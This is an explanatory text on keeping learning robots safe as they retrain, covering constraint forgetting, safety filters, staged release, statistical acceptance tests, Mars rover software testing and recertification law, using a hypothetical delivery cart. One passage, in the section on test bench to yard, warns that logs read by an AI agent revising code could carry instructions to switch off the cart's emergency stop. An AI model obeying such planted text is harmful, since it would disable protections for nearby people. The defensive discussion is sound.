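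Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm from Tetteh and Fleming's tests, has no memory of earlier tasks. At each update, it uses current data to estimate reward and cost, then selects the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that stay within the cost limit and differ only slightly from the previous policy. Limiting the size of each update doesn't prevent forgetting either, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

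Coursey and colleagues tested two ways of adding safety to consolidation. Safe EWC subtracts the cost from the reward, so the machine trains on

r − βC, with β = 5.

Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged and divides each sample's contribution to F by one plus its cost. This gives less protection to weights that produced unsafe behaviour, so later training can change them more easily.

### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

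The team tested eight methods in simulation, with five random seeds each. The half-cheetah, a two-legged robot, earns reward for moving forward and incurs a penalty whenever it exceeds 3.2 metres per second. Every million time steps, the team removed its front or back leg or restored the missing one, and each version of the body recurred at least once. A four-legged "ant" went through the same sequence, losing two legs at a time. A robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three, without tipping a coffee mug in its way.

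The forgetting score is how much reward the robot lost between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, as a share of the reward it had gained by training. A score of 0.588 means it lost about 59% of that gain. For the arm, the table gives the success rate instead.

| Method | Half-cheetah forgetting | Half-cheetah cost | Half-cheetah reward | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
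| Plain training (PPO) | 0.242 | 7,368 | 2,079 | 89% | 112,210 |
| Constrained optimisation (CPO) | 0.588 | 496 | 1,536 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO with a self-adjusting cost penalty | 0.242 | 577 | 1,488 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Consolidation alone | 0.242 | 6,423 | 2,037 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Replay | 0.173 | 667 | 505 | Ran out of memory | – |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 0.221 | 6,294 | 2,067 | 79% | 126,259 |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 393 | 1,631 | 14% | 25,014 |

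On the half-cheetah, Safe EWC had the lowest cost and the second-lowest forgetting score. Replay forgot slightly less, but only because it had learned so little, with a reward less than a third of Safe EWC's. Learning so little also kept replay's cost low, because a robot that moves slowly doesn't break a speed limit.

Consolidation reduced forgetting less than the comparison with CPO suggests. Consolidation alone had exactly the same forgetting score as plain training and as PPO with a self-adjusting cost penalty, which has no memory mechanism. CPO also builds on a different training algorithm from the others, which may explain part of its higher score. On the ant, consolidation made a small difference (0.008 against 0.022 for plain training), but most methods were still improving when the sequence ended and had little to forget.

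Cost-Fisher EWC hardly reduced cost, which isn't surprising because the method makes unsafe behaviour easier to change but doesn't steer the robot toward safer behaviour. On the half-cheetah, where each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, it can at most halve a sample's influence.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The published reward, forgetting and cost match those for consolidation alone to the last digit, so the penalty probably had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number, and adding a fixed number to a loss doesn't change the direction in which training moves the weights. Coursey and colleagues suggest instead that the penalty was too weak to compete with the other terms.

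The results for the arm were much less encouraging. Safe EWC cut the cost by 78% compared with plain training, but it succeeded only 14% of the time, and an arm can avoid knocking over a mug by barely moving. The choice of β may partly explain the low success rate, because a mug lying on its side adds a cost of 90 per step, which takes 450 points off the reward, while a speeding half-cheetah loses only 5. CPO kept an 85% success rate with 39% less cost than plain training, but costs varied so widely between seeds and tasks that this difference is uncertain.

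None of the columns directly measures whether a robot forgot its limit. The forgetting score measures lost reward or success, and the cost totals violations over the whole of training. The best evidence comes from the moments when the arm's task changed. With CPO, the cost jumped when the arm first switched from the tap to the button and again when the button task came back, although the rule about the mug never changed. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but it also did much less.

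### What the earlier study adds

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, had already compared CPO, consolidation and Safe EWC on the half-cheetah and the ant. They reported each body separately, which shows how uneven the results are. Their score is the percentage drop from the last reward on the same body, so it isn't directly comparable with the later scores.

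| Half-cheetah | CPO | Consolidation alone | Safe EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting, intact body | 47% | 26% | 20% |
| Forgetting, back leg missing | 68% | 72% | 62% |
| Forgetting, front leg missing | 108% | 31% | 36% |
| Cost, intact body | 787 | 25,044 | 680 |

Both consolidation methods helped when the intact body returned, but all three methods lost most of their reward when the back leg was missing. These main results don't include plain PPO. In a shorter tuning test, the half-cheetah trained with its body intact and then without its back leg. Consolidation led to less forgetting than plain PPO at every penalty strength tested, though a stronger penalty didn't always help more. In the later study, plain PPO and consolidation scored equally, which suggests that some of the advantage over CPO came from using PPO instead of CPO's training algorithm.

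An important result for the cart from the 2025 study is that a single policy could learn to handle all the milder changes Coursey and colleagues tried, such as a different mass or friction, without special protection against forgetting. They chose to remove legs because that forces the robot to move in a different way.

### Measuring the loss of safe behaviour

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) measured how much safe behaviour survives retraining. Their main test was Frozen Lake, a small grid that an agent must cross without stepping into a hole. They trained the agent on one map, retrained it on a map with holes in different places, and tested it on the original map. After ordinary retraining, only 10% of test runs were safe. Consolidation raised this to 60%.

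After ordinary retraining, the agent still chose a safe move in 88% of the squares next to a hole, but one wrong choice on its usual route made nearly every run unsafe. A good average over many states can therefore hide an unsafe choice in a state the agent often visits.

Anisimov and colleagues' own method kept every run on the old map safe. Before retraining, it calculates a range for each weight. Any network whose weights all stay within these ranges still chooses safe moves on the old map. After each training step, the method moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

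The method uses a bound on probabilities to check a whole range of networks at once. Suppose three of the four moves from a square are safe. If the unsafe move were the most likely, its probability would be at least a quarter, so the safe moves would add up to at most three quarters. A network that gives the safe moves more than three quarters in total must therefore choose one of them when it takes the most likely move.

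The guarantee requires a finite set of states and a complete list of the unsafe moves in them, which are available for a grid but not for a yard. It doesn't ensure that the ranges contain a good policy for the new task. On the 4 × 4 map the retrained agent always reached its new goal, but on an 8 × 8 map its performance on the new task dropped somewhat.

### Trials on a real arm

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested safe learning combined with consolidation on a real KUKA industrial arm. They first trained a policy in simulation, randomly varying the joint behaviour and sensor noise so that it would work in a wide range of conditions. They then calculated how important each weight was and continued training on the real arm. The training algorithm reduces the safety cost when it exceeds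 its limit, raises reward when the cost is well below the limit, and balances the two in between.

In the first task, the arm had to reach one of four targets by moving two joints without exceeding their rotation limits. It trained on one target at a time for 100 episodes of up to ten seconds each, so training on all four took at most a little over an hour of movement. The team ran five seeds and compared versions with and without each component.

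Versions that trained only for reward learned to speed up, overshot the target and hit the rotation limits. Adding the safety objective without consolidation kept the safety penalty low, but the policy became too specialised and did worse on the other targets. Only the version with both the safety objective and consolidation improved on the original policy across all four targets, although it adapted more slowly. The last two versions differed only in consolidation, so comparing them gives clearer evidence for it than the mixed half-cheetah results.

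The second task was to grasp a small box without hitting its stand. After about half an hour of training on one box position, the real arm's grasping success rate rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost fell from 0.1 to zero. All the published success rates are multiples of 20%, so they may come from one attempt per seed. If so, the arm went from one success in five attempts to three in five.

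The penalty in this method pulls the policy towards the one trained in the simulator, so it protects what the robot learned before delivery. If the cart used this method, nothing would protect what it learned during its first winter on site. The penalty also applies only to the policy, so the network that estimates cost adapts freely and can forget which actions were dangerous under earlier conditions. Josifovski and colleagues assume that later changes stay within the range they simulated, and their method can't yet detect changes outside that range.

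Few other experiments on real robots measure safety during continued learning. Cao and colleagues, whose Simplex design has a verified teacher ready to take over, trained a four-legged robot for 20 episodes of 15 seconds, or five minutes in total. Continued learning reliably kept the robot safe with the teacher but not without it. They also switched the teacher off in the last episode to see whether the learner had picked up the safe behaviour, which is a useful check if somebody is there to catch the robot.

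Other recent work has greatly reduced forgetting but measures it by task success. *ACCRUE* (2026), a method for large pre-trained robot models, lowered a forgetting score from 0.529 with ordinary replay to 0.037. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) reports forgetting below 5% on two simulated benchmarks and warns that success rates don't certify reliability in the real world. A robot could score perfectly on either measure while gradually working closer to people.

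### Slow changes that nobody announces

Coursey and colleagues told the learner when each task began and ended. Consolidation needs this because it has to save the old weights before new training changes them. In a yard where friction falls a little every day, there is no obvious moment to save them.

If the cart saved its weights on a schedule, the penalties would add up. After 150 daily saves with unchanged importance values, the combined penalty would be 150 times as strong as a single one and would pull towards the average of all 150 networks. In the single-weight example, new training with a stiffness of 1 would then move the weight less than 0.1% of the way from that average to its new target value. The cart would almost stop learning, and its policy would stay about halfway between summer and winter.

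Saving the weights only when a monitor detects a change avoids this, but a slow change may already have altered the weights by the time the monitor detects it. Coursey and colleagues expect subtle changes to be easier for the learner but harder to detect, and leave both questions to future work. Nobody has tested these methods on months of gradual drift.

Replay has a different problem, which is that old and new records can contradict each other. A July record shows the cart cornering safely at 3 metres per second, and a January record shows it skidding at the same speed on the same corner. If the network's inputs don't include friction, training will settle on some compromise between the two. Adding the result of the morning braking test as an input resolves the contradiction and lets the network learn one policy for the whole range of friction. Coursey and colleagues found that one policy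 was enough for this kind of change. The network would still need winter examples in its training data all year round.

The controller should also forget some old behaviour. If a technician fits a weaker type of brake, the stopping distances that were safe last year are now too short. Consolidation would keep pulling the network back towards them, and SafeAdapt's guarantee would hold only for the old brakes. Zhou and colleagues recommend reassessing old safety labels against the machine's current dynamics and sensors. Each stored example therefore needs a note of the parts and conditions it came from, like the entries in a constraint record, so that the cart can discard outdated examples after a repair.

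### Freezing the safety filter

A simpler approach is to let the driving network learn freely behind a safety filter with fixed settings. Training never changes the filter, so it can't erase the filter's safety limits.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that safety filtering needn't reduce performance in the long run. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every action that would take the machine out of its safe set and no others. Every policy is then safe behind the filter, even during training. The filter never changes the actions of the best safe policy, so the best policy the machine can learn behind the filter is as good as the best safe policy without it.

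The experiments used a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting obstacles or walls. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the car could stop safely. It allowed no violations in five seeds of either task, and the final reward was at least as high as in training without a filter. Another filter, which used a neural network's estimate of which states were safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than either method without a filter.

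The proof assumes that the dynamics and the filter stay the same. Oh and colleagues say that one filter can serve any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure don't change. A frozen filter therefore suits a cart that gets new jobs on the same floor, but not one whose floor is wearing out.

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a safety filter with a fixed model can fail when the dynamics change. In simulation, a quadrotor with an unexpected load had to fly between obstacles while the wind repeatedly reversed. The filter kept the quadrotor safe in only 46% of 26 runs, and the quadrotor never reached the goal. When a real quadrotor flew past an obstacle in wind from a fan, the fixed-model filter let it break the safety limit in six of eight flights. The group's small race car also crashed with a fixed tyre model, in this case because the model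 was too cautious and took the car off its planned path.

Learning can make a stale filter more dangerous. The cart's summer filter permits 3.40 metres per second, which is far too fast for the winter yard. A fixed driving program that never exceeds 2.4 metres per second would still happen to be safe there, but a network rewarded for speed will learn to drive as fast as the filter allows.

The filter therefore needs updating as conditions change, preferably without overwriting what it learned earlier. AL-Sunni and colleagues' own filter keeps a fixed collection of up to 250,000 possible models and uses whichever best predicts the last few movements, so the model for an old condition is still available when that condition returns. In tests on a real quadrotor, the filter replaced its old movement data in three control steps, or 0.06 seconds, and the quadrotor stayed within the limit in all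 eight flights. That result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 31% per flight. The guarantee also holds only if the collection includes a model at least as pessimistic as the actual conditions.

*FAITH* (2026) instead lets the filter keep learning, but separately from the driving network. The filter trains only for safety, so training for reward can't directly change its weights. Its stored data include earlier unsafe and near-unsafe moments to reduce forgetting. This separation seems sensible for a long deployment, although the filter is also a network and can forget whatever its stored data leave out.

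Any filter, frozen or not, can hide forgetting in the network behind it. If the cart's driving network has forgotten about ice, the filter may correct it at every corner, and the log will show safe driving. A fault in the filter would then expose all the forgetting at once. *CBF-RL* (2025) found that a policy trained only behind a filter worked well with the filter and much worse without it.

Zhou and colleagues recommend logging both the proposed action and the one the machine carried out. After each retraining, the cart could replay stored situations from last winter and count how many of the network's proposals a filter with the winter settings would reject. If the count rises from 2 to 30 per 100 proposals, the network has forgotten something, even if the cart hasn't broken a limit all summer.

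## Test the changed system before releasing it

Replaying last winter's near-misses shows whether a retrained network has lost what it learned about ice, but the network needs other tests before it drives the cart. Repeating every test after every update would take too long, and test drives carry their own risks. The cart's operators therefore have to decide which earlier test results still apply to the updated network.

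### Which evidence survives a change

A test result stays useful while its assumptions hold. Zhou and colleagues list the checks needed for different kinds of change in their survey of self-improving robots. The table applies their list to the cart.

| Change | Old evidence that can survive | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained driving network | Friction, brake and camera tests | Safety costs in old and current conditions, including any accidents during training |
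| Move to another yard | Brake and timing tests | Whether earlier tests covered conditions like those in the new yard |
| New camera or brakes | Tests that didn't use the replaced part | Sensing errors, braking strength, timing, and the states in which the fallback takes over |
| New monitor or fallback | The stopping-distance formula | Missed hazards, response delays, and whether the fallback can still stop the cart in time |
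| Many updates in a row | Each result, for the version tested | The total chance of error, and whether the test data are still fresh |

Zhou and colleagues say they combined the checks from separate studies, so the list is a sensible starting point but not a proven procedure. The list is much easier to apply if each constraint has a record of its assumptions. KnowBody, a system in their survey, does something similar automatically. When it revises its estimate of the robot's body, it suspends the rules that depend on that estimate until it has rechecked them.

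The parts also need testing together. Suppose a new vision network recognises people more reliably but takes 0.1 seconds longer to process each image. It passes its accuracy test and the brakes are unchanged. But at 3.20 metres per second, even half that delay would use up nearly all of the cart's margin, so with the full delay the cart could not stop in time. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the policy, sensor processing, monitor, backup controller and hardware as one system. Retraining the driving network can also stop an unchanged monitor from working properly, because the cart visits different states and the network may supply the monitor's inputs.

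### Accepting an update is not releasing it

Zhou and colleagues distinguish between accepting an update and releasing it. An accepted version becomes the starting point for later learning, while a released version has permission to operate the machine under stated conditions and safeguards. The cart could accept a new network every night in November while October's network does all the driving. Even a short trial drive needs a restricted release.

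This separation partly answers an argument about language models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that evaluators test a fixed model and assume people will use the same one. If the model keeps learning from its users, its weights change, and after enough changes the test report no longer describes the model in use.

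The argument applies fully to a cart whose driving network changes every night. If the cart instead learns in the background and drives on a frozen version released once a month, the network that was tested is the one that drives. But the yard can still change after a release, so each release needs an expiry date.

The article suggests a drift bound, which would trigger a new evaluation when a model moves too far from its tested state. This is a useful alarm, but a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. In Anisimov and colleagues' grid experiment, one wrong choice on the agent's usual route made nearly every run unsafe.

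### From the test bench to the yard

The safety requirements come first, and the learning software must not be able to edit them. For the cart, these include the 2.0-metre stopping distance, the cost budget and the emergency stop. Zhou and colleagues also warn that logs and other outside text can contain instructions. If an AI agent reads the cart's logs while revising its code, a message in them must not be able to switch off the emergency stop.

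The new version then needs tests in both old and current conditions right after the update, because averages over a longer period can hide early failures. The old version should take the same tests for comparison, since almost any update looks good in a dry week. The final test should use data that played no part in choosing the update. If each unsafe network has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck and the cart tries 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

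Next, the new network can run on the cart without controlling it. The old network drives while the new one receives the same sensor data, and the cart records what the new one would have done. If the safety filter would have accepted the new network's proposals in all of 300 hard-braking situations, the rate of bad proposals in such situations is probably below 1%. At 20 hard stops a day, collecting 300 takes 15 days. But the old network still decides where the cart goes, so if the new one would take a corner half a metre wider, the recording can't show what it would do next.

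A limited release fills that gap. The cart could start at 1 metre per second in an empty part of the yard, then work at normal speed on dry ground, and only later drive everywhere. It should switch versions while parked, because a new controller that takes over mid-turn may start in a state it can't recover from.

The cart also needs to keep the previous version and a rule for returning to it. When it goes back, it should restore the old network but keep the current limits, because the brake pads will still be worn and the floor still wet. If in January it restored everything it used in July, its speed limit would be 3.40 metres per second, when the safe winter speed is 2.48. If no stored version suits the present hardware, the cart should use a fallback.

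### Tests that can refuse an update

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a test that can turn down an update for lack of evidence. The user chooses a minimum performance ρ₋ and an acceptable error rate δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded data to pick one candidate policy and the rest to test it once. It adopts the candidate only if

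lower confidence bound on performance ≥ ρ₋,

and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". The chance of adopting a policy below the minimum is at most δ.

The test uses records of the old policy to estimate how the candidate would perform. If the candidate is twice as likely as the old policy to take the recorded actions, that record counts double. A record's weight is the product of these likelihood ratios at every step, so it can become extreme. If the candidate is 1.2 times as likely to take each of 20 actions, the record gets a weight of about 38, and a few such records can dominate the estimate. The old policy must also have chosen its actions partly at random, because a controller that always does the same thing in the same state leaves no evidence about the alternatives.

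Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid, on advertising data, and on a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill. With the most cautious bound, the algorithm never changed the policy after 50 recorded attempts at the hill, but 900 were enough for an improvement. In the hill task, it wrongly classified a policy as safe less than 0.6% of the time, well below the permitted 5%. The guarantee depends on the environment staying the same, and Thomas and colleagues warn that it is only approximate otherwise.

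Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extended the idea to unwanted behaviour that the user defines. Their algorithms, which they call Seldonian, must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm produces from the data, and g is positive if that policy behaves worse than the user allows. In simulations of insulin treatment for diabetes, g measured whether a new policy would make dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often produced policies that did, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm produced none in 200 trials, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. It needed three to six months of daily data to improve the treatment safely. The cart's yard could go from summer to winter while the cart collected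 that much data.

Other methods compare the candidate with the current policy. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) adopts a new driving policy only if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) makes a similar comparison for safety, using data from the policy already in service. Zhou and colleagues point out that beating an unsafe policy isn't enough. Comparing only with the last version also lets small losses build up. If each update may be 1% worse than the one before, 180 updates could leave 16% of the original performance. The cart should therefore also compare every candidate with a fixed minimum.

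Refusing a new version can be unsafe, because the old version stays in use. If the cart refuses a new network in December because it has too little data on ice, it may keep driving with an old one that has had no exposure to ice. When the evidence for the old version has also expired, a refusal should trigger a fallback.

### How risk adds up over updates

An acceptable risk for one update can become too large over a deployment. Suppose the cart changes its network every day for 180 days, and each version has at most a 0.001 chance of breaking a safety limit before the next one replaces it. The chance of at least one violation is then at most

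180 × 0.001 = 0.18.

This sum, called the union bound, holds even if the violations are related. If they were independent and each had the full 0.001 chance, the total chance would be 16.5%, so the bound is close. To keep the total below 5%, each version's chance would have to be below 0.00028.

The sum also requires all 180 individual bounds to be valid. If they rely on a friction estimate that goes out of date on day 60, the remaining 120 versions have no known bound, and neither does the total. Direct testing can't replace the missing bounds, because showing a daily risk below 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 representative days without a violation. In practice, most of the evidence has to come from models and simulations, which can also go out of date.

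Zhou and colleagues also count the risk from rejected trials, recovery and resetting. If the cart test-drives five candidates for every one it adopts, and each test drive has a 0.001 chance of a violation, the 900 test drives alone bring the bound to 0.90.

Wrongly accepting an update is a separate error from causing harm, but its probability accumulates in the same way. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" (Thomas et al., 2015) bounded the chance of at least one wrong acceptance over k rounds at 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ, up to a maximum of 1. With δ = 0.05 and 180 rounds, the original bound is 10%, but the corrected bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

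Releasing less often makes it much easier to collect enough test data. Six monthly tests can share a total error of 5% if each uses δ = 0.0083. With the most cautious of the 2015 bounds, each test then needs about 1.5 times as much data as at δ = 0.05, and the cart has a month to collect it. Daily tests would each need about 2.4 times as much as at δ = 0.05, with only a day to collect it. Thomas and colleagues preferred to reuse old test data so that the test set grows, and considered the resulting bias small. Their low error rates support this for short experiments, but over months of reuse the cart could gradually overfit to the test set.

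### Updates that carry their proof with them

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes how to update a model together with the mathematical proof that its controller is safe. For example, one proof for a braking car relies on the car being more than v²/(2B) from an obstacle, where v is the car's speed and B is its maximum braking deceleration. When engineers measure B, software inserts the value into both the model and the proof. Other updates add a disturbance or let a stationary obstacle move, and change the controller and the proof to match.

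The machine starts with several such models, takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and discards any model that its observed motion contradicts. Suppose the cart has models with friction of 0.25, 0.4 and 0.6. At first it must keep to 2.48 metres per second, the limit under the most slippery model. A low-speed test stop with a deceleration of 5.9 metres per second squared rules out the two lower values, so the limit rises to 3.40 metres per second. The learning algorithm can deliberately choose informative actions like this test stop, provided they are also safe under every remaining model.

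In 1,000 simulated training episodes of adaptive cruise control, the method had no safety violations and avoided 204 more crashes than an earlier approach. The unknown error in the car's acceleration stayed constant within each episode of up to 100 steps, which is much easier to handle than an error that changes over a season of wear.

The safety proof requires an accurate model to be in the set. Discarded models don't return during a task, so after a frost the cart would have no model with a friction of 0.25, and the proof would no longer apply. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set when a car switches subtasks. The cart could do the same every morning and stay at the cautious limit until its first braking test. That wouldn't cover an afternoon frost or friction below 0.25. The method also doesn't prove that arbitrary changes to a neural network are safe.

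### How Curiosity got new driving software

Curiosity's traction control software shows how thoroughly a team can test one change when it has time and a duplicate machine. Engineers designed the software to reduce wheel damage. It isn't a learned update, but it changed how an ageing rover drove where no technician could reach it.

*Traction Control Design and Integration Onboard the Mars Science Laboratory Curiosity Rover*, by Toupet, Biesiadecki and colleagues, describes tests of the traction control software in simulation and on two test rovers. One of these, Scarecrow, has Curiosity's suspension but a mass of only 318 kg, so it weighs about as much on Earth as Curiosity does on Mars. It drove over a metal dome with a force sensor underneath and over rocks cemented into tiles. On fairly easy ground, the software reduced the load on leading front wheels by 19% and on leading middle wheels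 by 11%.

The tests also showed that, on high-friction ground, a middle wheel could lift off and keep rising. The team found an arrangement of rocks that reliably caused this, then added code to detect the rising wheel and bring it down. The problem mattered on Mars too. On the first Mars drives chosen for analysis, the detector triggered about every 2.4 metres, usually for a few seconds.

The team reused much of its earlier test evidence because it loaded traction control as a patch each time the computer started, instead of replacing all the flight software. The patch was less than 0.5% of the size of a full version, and project rules required the team to retest only driving and fault protection. An earlier full update had added places where such a patch could connect.

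According to JPL's *An Algorithm Helps Protect Mars Curiosity's Wheels* (2017), the software went to Mars in March 2017 after 18 months of testing and was released there in several stages.

| Stage | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Sol 1644 | Uploaded the patch and confirmed that the rover had saved the right settings |
| Sol 1646 | Drove 5 metres, recording data eight times as often as usual |
| Sol 1662 | Drove 20 metres with the same detailed recording, then reviewed the results with management |
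| Sol 1678 | Began routine use |

JPL dates management's approval to 8 June, while Toupet and colleagues date it to April. Sol 1678 fell in late April, so the June approval may have been a later formal decision.

Toupet and colleagues describe no trial in which the new software calculated wheel speeds without controlling the wheels. After release, however, the rover kept calculating the speeds that the old method would have chosen, so the team could compare the two methods. Drivers could also easily revert by turning traction control off. They did so for wheel inspections and for one 10-metre stretch that resembled ground where the software had stopped an earlier drive.

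The benefit was difficult to measure on Mars because the team couldn't spare time to drive the same ground twice. The 18.7% drop in motor current came from comparing 3.6 km before and after release, and the terrain differed. In an earlier comparison of shorter stretches with similar slopes, current fell by 10% in the front wheels and 7% in the rear. Both results suggest the software helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

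A process this long suits a new algorithm that should work for years, but it would be useless for a friction estimate that goes out of date in weeks. To keep such an estimate current, the team would have to approve the update method in advance and let the machine calculate the new values.

### Keeping the safety case current

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. Engineers traditionally finish it before the system enters service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) reports that, in this tradition, having to update the argument after operation means it was invalid to begin with. That standard is reasonable for a machine that stays the same, but the safety case for a cart that keeps learning would need updating within weeks.

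*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes keeping the safety argument up to date throughout a system's life, using an example from aviation. Later work connects individual claims in the argument to measurements called safety performance indicators. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires these indicators (*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, 2024).

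One claim about the cart might be that it can stop within 2.0 metres. The indicator could be the share of hard stops longer than predicted, with a threshold of 5%. If the share reaches 8%, the claim and every claim that depends on it are marked as unsupported in the safety case. The cart may then have to stop working near people, but the evidence about its battery life remains valid.

Dividing the argument into modules makes those connections easier to follow. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines modules with a way to recheck design assumptions during operation. Ankit, Khoshmanesh and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases*, developed a way to find which parts of a safety case a system change affects. Both approaches would help with selective retesting.

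These methods are still being developed. In 2023 Denney and colleagues described their extension to operational updates as ongoing work, and according to the 2024 paper, there was no known published template for using these indicators in a safety case. Even an up-to-date safety case can give false reassurance, for example if the cart has braked hard only on dry ground.

### Who approves an update when nobody is there

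Suppose the cart can contact its operators only once every 30 days. If they must approve every change, the cart may have to drive for weeks with a speed limit already found to be too high. But if the cart approves every change itself, a fault in its test could let through one bad update after another.

Delaying an update that would loosen a limit usually does little harm. If friction recovers in spring and the cart keeps its winter speed limit until the next contact, it drives 27% slower than it could, for at most 30 days. If contact comes only twice a year, the same rule could slow the cart's work for months, and the case is stronger for letting the cart raise the limit itself within a range people have already approved.

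| Update | Who should approve it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lower speed limit after a bad braking test | The cart, immediately | Waiting could cause a collision |
| A higher speed limit within a range approved in advance | The cart, after a test that its learning software can't change | People have already checked the method and the range |
| A retrained driving network | A person, at the next contact | Its behaviour is hard to test fully on site |
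| A new monitor, fallback or approval test | A person, at the next contact | The cart would be relying on the part it had just changed |
| A shorter required stopping distance, or permission to cross the rug | The owner | No measurement can settle it |

Human approval has weaknesses too, because the operators see only what the cart's sensors recorded and their answer can arrive after conditions have changed. If friction falls at the rate in the earlier yard example, it could drop from 0.50 when the cart tests a network to 0.43 when the approval arrives 30 days later. The operators should therefore state the conditions their approval covers, such as friction above 0.45, and the cart should do a braking test before acting on it.

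## Meet the rules for recertifying a system that changes

Recertification is a renewed, documented decision that a system is safe to operate after time has passed or something has changed. Most laws tie it to an identifiable event, such as a redesign or a software release. But a learned limit can change without either, and so can the conditions the machine works in, such as when a yard becomes slippery.

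Two delivery carts of the same model have been working for four months. Friction in the yard has fallen from 0.6 to 0.32, at the same steady rate as in the earlier examples. The learning cart has measured this and lowered its own speed limit from 3.40 to 2.72 metres per second. Nobody released any software, and only one stored number changed. The frozen cart has its learning switched off and still drives at up to 3.40 metres per second. It now needs 2.86 metres to stop from that speed, so it would hit a person 2.0 metres ahead at about 2.3 metres per second.

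If only a change to the product can trigger a new assessment, the dangerous frozen cart won't get one because it hasn't changed, while the learning cart will, even though it is safe.

### What counts as a change

EU law treats both carts as machinery. The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, cegate's guide for manufacturers, gives 20 January 2027 as the date it applies in full, so the old directive still governs new carts in December 2026.

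Under the new regulation, a machine needs a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification", which can be physical or digital. The definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also require new protective devices that affect the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The learning cart's new limit doesn't meet this definition, because its manufacturer planned for learning, and driving more slowly adds no collision risk.

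Restoring the cart's old speed the following spring, as friction recovers, is more difficult. Planned learning still isn't a substantial modification, but the regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The cart can therefore raise its speed limit only within a range that the manufacturer has already assessed.

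Responsibility is clearest when a person makes the change. Taylor Wessing's *New rules for machinery products* (2023) explains that anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A warehouse owner could easily take on those obligations by installing another company's learning software. When the cart adjusts its own limit as designed, nobody has modified it in this sense, so the original manufacturer presumably remains responsible.

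Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an outside body must assess, including safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The cart's learned speed limit falls into this category because its purpose is to protect people, while a network that only picks the quickest route probably doesn't. According to Intertek (2025), a testing company, the regulation doesn't explicitly define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms, and the term covers much more than many technologists assume. If it covers any safety component that a company trained with machine learning, the manufacturer will need an outside assessment even if it switches off the learning.

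UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires road vehicle manufacturers to run a certified process for managing software updates, and the certificate lasts three years at most. The manufacturer must check whether each update affects anything the vehicle's approval depends on. If it does, the approval authority has to agree before the update goes out. The regulation defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including changes to configuration parameters. If the cart were a driverless van, its speed limit would arguably be such a parameter, but no package would have delivered the new value, so relearning seems to fall outside the definition.

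The EU's rules for driverless vehicles leave a similar gap. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) provides for an identification number, defined by the manufacturer, that represents the software relevant to a vehicle's approval. Unless the manufacturer includes learned values in that number, two vans with the same number could have different learned speed limits, and an inspector who checked the number would not see the difference.

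The US military has the clearest rule on learning. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires new testing if a system's operating state changes, for example because of machine learning. The tests must show that the system has kept its safety features and still works as intended. A weapon that relearned a limit in its fourth month of operation would therefore need retesting, even if the new limit were more cautious. This closes the gap in the software rules, but a weapon that adjusted itself every morning would need retesting every day and could never be deployed.

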